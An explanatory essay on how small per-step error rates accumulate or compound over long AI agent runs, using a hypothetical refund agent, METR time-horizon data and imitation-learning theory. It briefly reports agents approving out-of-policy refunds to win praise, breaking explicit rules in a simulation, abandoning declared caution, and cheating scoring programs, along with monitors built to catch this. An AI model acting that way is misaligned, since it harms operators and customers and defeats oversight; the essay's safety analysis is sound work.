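# How small tendencies compound in long-running AI agents, and the case for engineering safety at the system level

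## Long-running agents and the argument about them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as looking up an order or sending an email, receives the result and chooses again, until the task is complete or something stops it. Many agents finish within minutes. Others work for hours or days, and a business can leave one on the same job for weeks, during which it takes thousands of actions that mostly go unreviewed. Some researchers and companies that build these agents worry that a tendency too weak to notice in any single action may still determine the outcome of the whole run. They conclude that a better model will not be enough, and that safety must also come from the tools, memory, limits, monitoring and human approval around the model. Others expect better models to solve most of the problem.

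### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) by itself turns text into more text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in software called a harness, which builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the harness can run for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The trained model without the harness is the base model.

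One pass through the loop is a step, and the whole sequence from start to stop is a run, or trajectory. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is typical. Before the first step, it assembles a system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, from parts that include behavioural rules, guidance on each tool and notes from earlier sessions. At each step, the harness assembles the current conversation and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a final answer, the run ends. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and, if the conversation has grown past a set length, condenses it before the next step.

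A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. The base model usually stays fixed during a run, so any change in its behavior between step 5 and step 5,000 has to come from the context. By step 5,000, much of the context records the agent's own earlier actions and their results.

When a long task outgrows the model's context, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that this can cause failures, because it is hard to know which details later steps will need, and anything the summary omits is lost unless a full log is kept elsewhere. An agent can also have persistent memory, which means it writes notes to a file and reads them back after the original context is gone. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude kept tallies and maps over thousands of steps of a Pokémon game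 and resumed from its notes after each context reset. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes persistent memory from context length, which is how much a model can take in, and from task horizon, which is the number of steps a task requires. An agent with an enormous context can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones, and an agent with a short context can complete a very long task by summarising heavily.

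The harness also determines what the agent is able to do. A line in the system prompt that forbids refunds above €100 works only if the model complies. A gate is a software check that blocks the refund whatever the model outputs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, treats verification and governance as one of the harness's six components. Others include the context manager and the control loop. The model, harness, tools, memory, permissions, monitors, people and any other agents together make up the system.

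### When a run lasts a month

Agents on very long runs spend much of their time waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. In the meantime, its process may restart, a message may arrive twice or never, and the supplier may raise the price after the order is placed. Engineers handle crashes by recording the result of every step that touches the outside world, so that the program can rebuild its state and skip what it has already done. Prakash stresses that an agent can survive a crash and still do the wrong thing. The record preserves the agent's mistakes along with its good work.

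Suppose a retailer puts an agent in charge of customer refunds. The agent reads each claim, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and either pays or declines. It also keeps notes on how it handled unusual cases. It takes 200 steps a day for 30 days, or 6,000 steps. Its per-step rate, the chance that it issues a refund the policy does not authorise at any given step, is 1 in 10,000.

The refund agent's numbers are invented, but the rate is plausible. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) counted 3 breaches of explicit rules in 8,168 actions by two Claude-based agents living in a simulated town. That rate, 0.04%, is nearly four times the refund agent's. Stealing credits from a simulated neighbour differs from overpaying a customer, so the comparison supports little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

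A failure similar to the refund agent's has occurred in practice. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report of a story by the American broadcaster CNBC, describes a customer-service agent that IBM found approving refunds outside policy. Such refunds had led to positive reviews, which the agent had begun to pursue. DigitalToday, reporting the same story, attributes the account to Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president for security, who blamed unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions and ruled out a technical defect. Neither report gives the number of refunds or describes the agent's design, so the case remains an anecdote, though a relevant one.

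### Accumulation and compounding

Harm can grow over a run by accumulation or by compounding. In accumulation, the chance p(t) that step t contains an unauthorised refund is the same at every step. The refund agent is as reliable on day 30 as on day 1, and the retailer's losses rise only because the agent has taken more steps. In compounding, earlier acts raise p(t) or make later refunds larger.

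Compounding might begin on day 4, when the agent refunds a parcel that a customer reports as lost, although the carrier has a signature for it. The agent then writes a note: "lost parcel, refund in full". On day 9 a similar claim comes in, and the harness loads the note into the context. The chance of a second unauthorised refund is now higher than 1 in 10,000, because the agent is applying what looks like a house rule. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in agents' memory, includes nearly the same customer-service risk, in which an agent that remembers refunding lost packages also refunds packages that customers signed for. In another of its scenarios, an assistant proposes paying all claims below 15 to 20 yuan without investigation, which invites customers to abuse the policy. Both scenarios illustrate a risk but don't measure how often it occurs. In the IBM case, if the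 reports are right, the behaviour compounded through an incentive, because praise for one refund made the next more likely.

The total number of unauthorised refunds can grow whether errors accumulate or compound. To distinguish the two, we can compare one agent that works for 30 days with thirty agents that each work for a single day on the same claims, each starting with an empty context and no notes. Both arrangements produce the same number of unauthorised refunds on average if errors merely accumulate, but the month-long agent produces more if errors compound from one day to the next. The distinction also affects which remedies work. Wiping the notes every night can reduce compounding but does nothing about accumulation, while a gate on large payments limits the damage in both cases.

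The rate can change without compounding. For example, the weeks after Christmas may bring harder claims, which raise p(t) even though earlier refunds did not cause the rise. Feedback can also lower the rate, as when an agent notices a mistake, records it and avoids it from then on.

Much of the literature calls all of this "drift", but the word is best kept for a lasting change in an agent's behaviour during deployment, away from what its operator specified or first observed. Compounding can cause drift in that sense, but accumulation cannot, because behaviour that continues at a constant rate has not changed. Published usage is looser. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses "safety drift" to mean that an agent's declared caution wears away over many turns, so that it refuses in words and later carries out the unsafe action anyway. *SafetyDrift*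 (2026) uses the term for any sequence of actions that each look safe but together do harm, which can happen even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Evidence of drift in one of these senses is therefore not evidence of drift in another.

### The argument

Put in order, the case for securing safety in the system runs as follows.

1. Training leaves small unwanted tendencies in the base model.
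2. A long run gives each of these tendencies thousands of chances to show itself.
3. The agent's history, its persistent memory and the incentives in its task can enlarge a tendency as the run goes on.
4. Short tests of the model miss much of this.
5. So developers must also secure safety in the system around the model.

The claim that training leaves tendencies behind is empirical, and it is easy to satisfy because any rate above zero is enough. Akkil and colleagues support it partly with other researchers' proofs that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour to which the base model gives some probability. But those proofs concern adversaries who craft the prompt, and the refund agent goes wrong without an adversary, so measured rates are better evidence. The claim about repetition is mostly arithmetic, but it depends on one empirical condition, that the rate seen in testing still holds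 in deployment.

Whether tendencies grow is also an empirical question, and it is the least settled part of the argument. Yu and colleagues report that declared caution eroded in several leading models, but the size of any such effect depends on the model, the harness and the task, so a result for one agent may not hold for another.

The claim about short tests is partly a matter of logic. In an example from *SafetyDrift*, reading an internal document and sending an email are each harmless, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email can leak the passwords. A check that looks at one action at a time cannot detect this. The rest of the claim describes current testing practice, which developers could change by running longer tests.

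The conclusion is an engineering judgement that depends on how much a wrong refund costs, how much delay a gate causes, how many honest customers it turns away, and what rate of wrong refunds the retailer can accept. Advocates also assume, usually without saying so, that checks outside the model fail less often than the model does, or at least on different occasions. A gate with the wrong threshold will fail on every claim that falls between that threshold and the right one.

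Emergence AI, a company that develops agents, made the argument in 2026 in the paper by Akkil and colleagues, alongside a 15-day simulation of agent societies. Akkil and colleagues worry that small biases in tool use, communication style or risk tolerance can compound through context, memory and feedback from other agents, and they call the deployed system, rather than the model in isolation, the relevant unit of safety analysis. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, went further in an interview with Mishra for the business site Verdict, saying that no amount of model-level safeguards would keep such systems predictable over time. That claim is much stronger than the "also" in the fifth step. Nitta recommends mathematical verification of what agents do, which his company offers. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) makes the narrower claim that,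 where a constraint is critical to safety, the system should not rely only on repeating it in prompts, on memory or on inspecting the final output.

OpenAI came to a similar position from experience. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) recounts how staff used a model built for very long tasks, saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not captured, and paused access. It attributes the behaviour mainly to the model's persistence, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted and kept it trying where earlier models gave up. It does not claim that small biases grew. Before restoring limited access, the company trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause it.

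### The case for waiting for better models

OpenAI's further training is some of the best evidence for the opposing view. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, trained them to remember better, and got a model that stayed aligned for longer. If ordinary training can reduce a weakness that appears only in long runs, it may reduce others too. A model that issued unauthorised refunds at a hundredth of the refund agent's rate per step could take a hundred times as many steps for the same expected number of them. Anthropic observes that more capable models are also better at recovering from errors, and an agent that catches its own mistakes interrupts the compounding as well as lowering the rate.

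Engineering around a model's faults can become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so it added context resets to the harness. The next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, and the resets were no longer useful. Controls also need continual adjustment. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards conservative, and has had to keep tuning them to reduce needless interruptions.

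The example of the resets may not generalise far. They compensated for something the model did badly, so a better model can do without them. Limits on what an agent can reach are different, and Anthropic argues for one in the same article. It moved passwords and access tokens out of the environment where Claude's code runs, reasoning that merely restricting a token relies on a guess about what Claude cannot do with it, and that this guess gets worse as Claude gets smarter. Better models also receive longer jobs and wider permissions. If the retailer responds to a tenfold fall in the per-step rate by giving the agent ten times as many claims, the expected number of unauthorised refunds does not change.

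## How small chances add up over thousands of steps

The expected number of unauthorised refunds is the per-step rate multiplied by the number of steps. For the refund agent, that is 0.0001 × 6,000, or 0.6 per run. This average differs from the chance that a given agent makes at least one unauthorised refund. A retailer with 1,000 such agents should expect about 600 unauthorised refunds a month.

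### The formula and the independence assumption

Let p be the per-step rate and n the number of steps. The chance that a single step contains no unwanted act is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance that all n steps are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one unwanted act in the run is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that the refund agent makes no unauthorised refunds in a month is 0.9999^6,000, or about 55%, so the chance that it makes at least one is about 45%. Of 1,000 such agents, about 549 would make none, 329 would make one and 122 would make two or more. The chance of an unauthorised refund on any single day is 2%, so a manager who watched one agent for a day would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

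By the same formula, the retailer needs a per-step rate below 1 − 0.99^(1/6,000), or about 1.7 in a million, to keep the chance of an unauthorised refund below 1% per run. That is some 60 times lower than the refund agent's rate. Even then, 1,000 agents would together make about ten unauthorised refunds a month.

The rate can vary from step to step. If harder claims arrive after Christmas, we add up the daily rates instead of using n × p, and the answer barely changes. Differences between runs matter much more. Suppose half of the agents work for branches with a badly written refund policy and make unauthorised refunds at twice the original rate, while the other half never make any. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected total is still 600. But each agent in the first half now has a 70% chance of making at least one unauthorised refund and the rest have no chance, so the chance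 for an agent picked at random falls from 45% to 35%.

| How the risk is spread over 1,000 agents | Expected unauthorised refunds | Agents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All have a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 600 | 451 |
| Half have 2 in 10,000, half have none | 600 | 349 |
| Ten have 1 in 100, the rest have none | 600 | 10 |

For the same average rate, the chance that a run contains at least one unwanted act is always lower when risk varies between runs, because repeat acts in the same run don't raise that chance. Without assuming independence, an average rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with any chance from 0.01% per run, if a few runs contain all the unwanted acts, to 60%, if no run contains more than one. The expected total is 600 with or without independence.

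Which figure matters depends on the harm. Refund losses add up, so the retailer should care about the total of 600 refunds. If the unwanted act were publishing the customer database, a second publication would add little harm, so the chance of at least one would matter more. The spread also affects detection, since ten agents with 60 unauthorised refunds each are far easier to find than 451 agents with one or two each.

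Agents that share a base model may also fail together. A claim whose wording misleads one agent will probably mislead the others, and customers share wording that works. The retailer might then see almost no unauthorised refunds for many months and several thousand in a single month, with the same long-run average.

### Errors that an agent can undo

The same algebra appears in a well-known argument that language models cannot be reliable over long outputs. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are bound to drift away from correct answers. If each token has a chance e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can make e smaller but cannot make it zero. LeCun's seminar slides,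 quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the condition "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that he also called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, in which Lex Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

The formula also assumes that once an output has left the set of correct answers, it can never return. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes that it fits real systems, in which a program or another model often checks the output and the first model tries again. If errors can be corrected this way, the formula does not apply to those systems.

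Repairing errors can make an agent much more likely to succeed at a long task. An agent that makes an error at 1% of its steps, on a task of 500 steps that must all be right, succeeds 0.7% of the time. If it notices and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and it succeeds 95% of the time. Without recovery, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens could make only about 7 errors per million tokens if it is to succeed half the time. More plausibly, agents make many more errors than that and fix most of them.

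*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence for this from transcripts of failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of its 31 runs, the older model, a version of GPT-4, failed by repeating an action that didn't work. The newer model, o1, did so in 2 of 32, although its failures came on harder tasks. The samples are small and both models are now old, but the change is large.

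Correcting errors afterwards helps the refund agent less than it helps a coding agent. The coding agent fails only if an error is still there at the end, whereas the refund agent has made an unauthorised refund as soon as the money is sent. It may notice later and ask for the money back, which reduces the loss, but a leaked password cannot be recalled. Only a correction made before the act lowers p. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor model of whether an agent finishes a long task, but a reasonable first estimate of whether it does something irreversible along the way.

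### Do agents fail faster or slower as a task goes on?

If an agent's chance of failure rises as it works, that would suggest compounding, while a constant chance would suggest only accumulation. Most of the evidence on this question comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa and colleagues, most of whom work there, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and had each AI agent attempt every task about eight times. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs for a task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. They found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that o3, one of the strongest models at the time, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

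Time horizons have since grown too long for the test to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

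A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR stresses that it is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A "rate of failure per minute" in this debate therefore means per minute of human work, which has no fixed relation to the number of steps the agent takes.

The simplest account of these curves comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon would then work like a half-life. By the same reasoning, the refund agent has a half-life of about 6,900 steps, or 35 days, which is how long it takes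 to reach a 50% chance of having made an unauthorised refund.

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute it works, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He had not done a formal statistical comparison, and he called for one.

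A constant hazard seems to fit wider data less well. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but under a constant hazard they would be only about three times shorter. More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%, well below the reported 35%. This is only a rough check, because the task lengths are estimates and the two groups may contain different kinds of work.

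Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The scale s sets how long the agent typically lasts. The shape k sets whether the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute, falls over time (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate. He gives a k of about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans, which means the hazard is 60% lower after ten hours than after one for those models and 77% lower for humans.

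If an agent's risk of failure fell as it worked through a task, an agent that survived the early hours of a long run would become more reliable. But it would fail more often on short tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant hazard. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon, the task length at which it fails once in a hundred attempts, of about 52 seconds. A Weibull curve with shape 0.6 gives about 3 seconds. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull's. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

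### Why the curves cannot settle it

This kind of falling curve can arise even if no agent becomes more reliable during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, are hard and half are easy. The agent has a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a constant 2% chance in each hour of an easy one.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the latest hour |
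|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 98% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 96% | 61% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 94% | 53% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 92% | 49% | 8% |

The average hazard falls from 26% to 8% an hour because the hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and by the fourth hour nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls within each task. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

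METR's tasks seem to be a mixture of this sort. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gives mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) measures how often an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all have the same outcome. This would happen about 60% of the time if human time determined the odds of success and attempts were independent, but it happened 83% of the time. Human time also predicts difficulty poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, because the longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI agents.

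Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the warning correct. If a log-logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, then falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce exactly that curve, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. Most of the ratios that Kwa and colleagues report are below a quarter. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same curve. Hamilton's shapes below 1 therefore describe the collection of tasks and do not show how the hazard changes within any one of them.

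Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve doesn't. In the example above, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 25% of the time if the task is hard and 96% if it is easy, for an average of about 61%. A single attempt at a two-hour task has the same success rate. The rates match because, under a constant hazard, getting through one hour twice is as likely as getting through two hours once. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two separate one-hour attempts are more likely to both succeed than one two-hour attempt is to succeed. Zhao therefore took the rate at which two attempts at a task of a given length both succeed, and looked for the task length at which a single attempt succeeds equally often. If that length is double the original, it indicates a constant hazard. A longer length indicates a falling hazard, and a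 shorter one indicates a rising hazard.

The method gave no evidence of falling hazards for any model when applied to METR's public records of individual runs. In the older of METR's two data releases, GPT-5 succeeded on both of two attempts at a task about as often as on a single attempt at a task only 23% longer, with an interval of 9% to 45%. If the hazard were constant, the second task would have to be 100% longer. The other four leading models in that release also showed a rising hazard. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rise. In a separate analysis that used only tasks on which METR had timed people, rather than estimating how long they would need, none of the ten models showed a clear rise.

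These results depend on assumptions that Zhao lists but that cannot be checked with the data. Attempts at the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If a server fault spoils several attempts at once, their outcomes will match for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao reduced this risk by comparing attempts launched at different times. The spread of difficulty must be the same at every task length, and the average curve must have the log-logistic form. Decisions about which attempts to repeat or discard must not distort the sample.

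The last assumption matters most for long-running agents. Reading the result as a change within a task assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for three more hours. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, and a four-hour task may be harder from its first minute. The agent would then fail more often on longer tasks without getting worse as it works. Zhao's results fit that explanation as well as they fit compounding errors. They remove the main statistical evidence that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, but they don't establish that agents become less reliable. To test that, researchers have to vary the length of the same task and score each step.

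### From failed tasks to harmful acts

Even a perfect explanation of why agents fail at tasks would leave much of the refund problem unsolved. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the refund agent's month counts as thousands of short tasks, most of which would take a person a few minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon can handle any one of them, but the retailer needs it to handle all of them, at a reliability that no horizon measures. METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks and very short ones. The refund agent already avoids unauthorised refunds at 99.99% of its steps and needs to reach 99.9998%.

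An agent's success rate also doesn't measure how often it causes harm, since an agent can fix a program but publish a password in the process, or give up without harming anyone. In the transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read, half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. Training an agent to persist would raise its success rate but, as with OpenAI's long-running model, also give it more chances to do something unwanted. METR does look for one kind of misconduct, cheating the scoring program, and reviewers can re-score those attempts. A failure in the final data may therefore reflect either a lack of skill or a detected cheat.

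The benchmark's tasks differ from the refund agent's. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes that none of the tasks involves other agents and that very few are "punishing". A task is punishing if a single mistake, such as an irreversible payment, can ruin the attempt. Horizons still indicate how much work people are likely to hand over, and so how large n may become. For the present question, Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about AI's wider effects.

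OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, so an average over all tasks describes neither. Unauthorised refunds may be just as unevenly spread across kinds of claim. The retailer could find out by giving the agent the same claims many times, as METR does with its tasks. If the unauthorised refunds fall on the same few kinds of claim, a gate that sends those claims to a person would stop most of them with little extra work. If they are scattered at random, the retailer has to check every payment or accept the unauthorised refunds.

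## How an agent's own history changes its next step

An agent rereads its own earlier actions at every step until compaction removes them from its context. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. Engineers use this tendency when they put worked examples in a prompt, but an agent's mistakes also serve as examples. After the refund agent has paid three claims it should have declined, its context contains three examples of paying such claims. If these make a fourth unauthorised refund more likely, the errors compound, because each refund adds another example.

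### A model of slips that cause slips

Call each unauthorised refund a slip, and suppose that each slip causes m further slips on average. Without feedback, the refund agent makes np = 0.6 slips per run. Those cause 0.6 × m more, which cause 0.6 × m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the series adds up to

np / (1 − m)

The expected total is 1.2 slips at m = 0.5 and 6 at m = 0.9. These values of m are illustrative rather than measured.

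| Further slips that each slip causes (m) | Expected slips per run | Expected slips in a run that has any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 13.3 |

The chance that a run contains at least one slip stays at 45% whatever the value of m, because no earlier slip can influence the first one. This kind of feedback adds slips only to runs that already contain one, so a test that records only whether each run was clean would not detect it.

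m depends on how much a slip raises the per-step slip rate and for how long. If a slip stays in the context for 1,000 steps, it must raise the rate from 1 to 6 in 10,000 throughout to give m = 0.5. If it stays for 5,000 steps, doubling the rate to 2 in 10,000 gives the same m. A stored note that outlasts the context can therefore do a lot of damage even if it raises the rate only slightly.

When m is 1 or more, each slip causes at least one more on average, so the total keeps growing until the run ends or someone intervenes. When m is below 1, the formula somewhat overstates the total for a finite run, because slips near the end have little time to cause others. It also doesn't account for agents that notice a slip and become more careful. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) also assumes that incidents trigger further incidents, and works out when an operator should stop delegating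 fully to an AI system and pay for human involvement. The answer depends on how incidents have been accumulating, so a fixed schedule of human checks would be a poor fit.

A badly written refund policy could cause several slips in the same run, so repeated slips are not proof of feedback. To measure m, researchers have to insert slips into an agent's history and compare what it does next with what it does after a clean history.

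### The theory of compounding errors

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example and trains the program to predict what the expert did.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can go badly wrong because the program's own actions determine which situations it meets next. If it steers a little too wide, it ends up at an angle the expert never drove at, and it has no examples of how to get back. Its error rate there can be far higher than the rate, ε, that its trainers measured on the expert's recordings. Over a task of T steps, the program can make as many as T²ε mistakes.

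The square comes from two effects of length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains them informally by assuming that the program is lost for good after its first mistake. A longer task makes a first mistake more likely and leaves more steps to spend lost. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the program spends an average of 0.5 steps lost in a task of 100 steps and 2 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the average. Over the refund agent's 6,000 steps, the average would be about 1,490 steps lost, compared with 0.6 mistakes if no mistake affected later steps.

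The remedy is to train the program on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In each round, the program attempts the task, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the trainers add these examples to the data and train the program again. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

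Their analysis bounds the extra cost at uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays fixed, the bound grows in proportion to the task's length, T. The bound comes from delaying the expert's takeover one step at a time. Each delay adds a chance ε of a wrong action, which raises the total cost by at most u, and after T delays the program is acting for the whole task. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if the mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, DAgger and similar methods do no better than behaviour cloning.

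The two bounds also define ε differently. In T²ε, it is the program's error rate in situations the expert reaches, and in uTε, it is the program's error rate in situations the program reaches by itself. A short test of the refund agent that starts with a clean context measures something like the first of these rates. The retailer needs to know the error rate on day 20, after the agent has filled its context with its own decisions.

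Later work showed that the program's shortfall need not grow with the square of the task's length, even without an expert to correct it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the measure of error that developers normally use to train language models. They proved that the data needed to match the expert need not grow with the task's length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the family of models is not too complex and includes one that matches the expert exactly. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their programs did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer.

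The requirement for an exact match is hard to meet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when no model in the family can reproduce the expert, as is likely when a model of limited size learns from text across the internet. Training can then produce a model whose error again grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, even when the family contains a model close to the target. Every method that adds up losses token by token has this limit. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but they require much more computation.

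These bounds describe the worst case across all possible tasks, so they don't predict how a particular agent will behave. Current agents are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This exposes the model to the consequences of its own mistakes, much as DAgger does. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how strongly an agent's errors lead to further errors.

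### Planted errors in a running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which every step is equally easy. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The main tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

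All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the failures. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the context and the buildup of the model's own wrong answers in it.

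To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a prepared history in which they controlled the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history was fully correct, which is the effect of length. It fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because they chose the errors themselves, a difficult stretch of the task cannot have caused both the earlier mistakes and the later ones. This is direct evidence of compounding, which METR's success curves could not provide.

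Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so size had largely removed the effect of a long history on accuracy. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever their context contains, including mistakes.

Training models to reason before answering did remove the effect. Qwen3 models trained this way were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or the models may treat each turn as new because the harness deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they wrote didn't refer back to earlier answers.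 Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did asking models to check their previous total first. The checks used up context, and some models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in more realistic work, using another team's annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistance, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running sum, because they count failures in which an agent kept repeating a mistake, and it may have done so because it never knew the right action.

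### A wrong number that persists

One mistake can make many later steps wrong without making the model more prone to error. If the running total is wrong by 10 at turn 50 and the model adds correctly from then on, every later total is wrong by 10. Sinha and colleagues exclude this effect from their scoring by counting a turn as correct when the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

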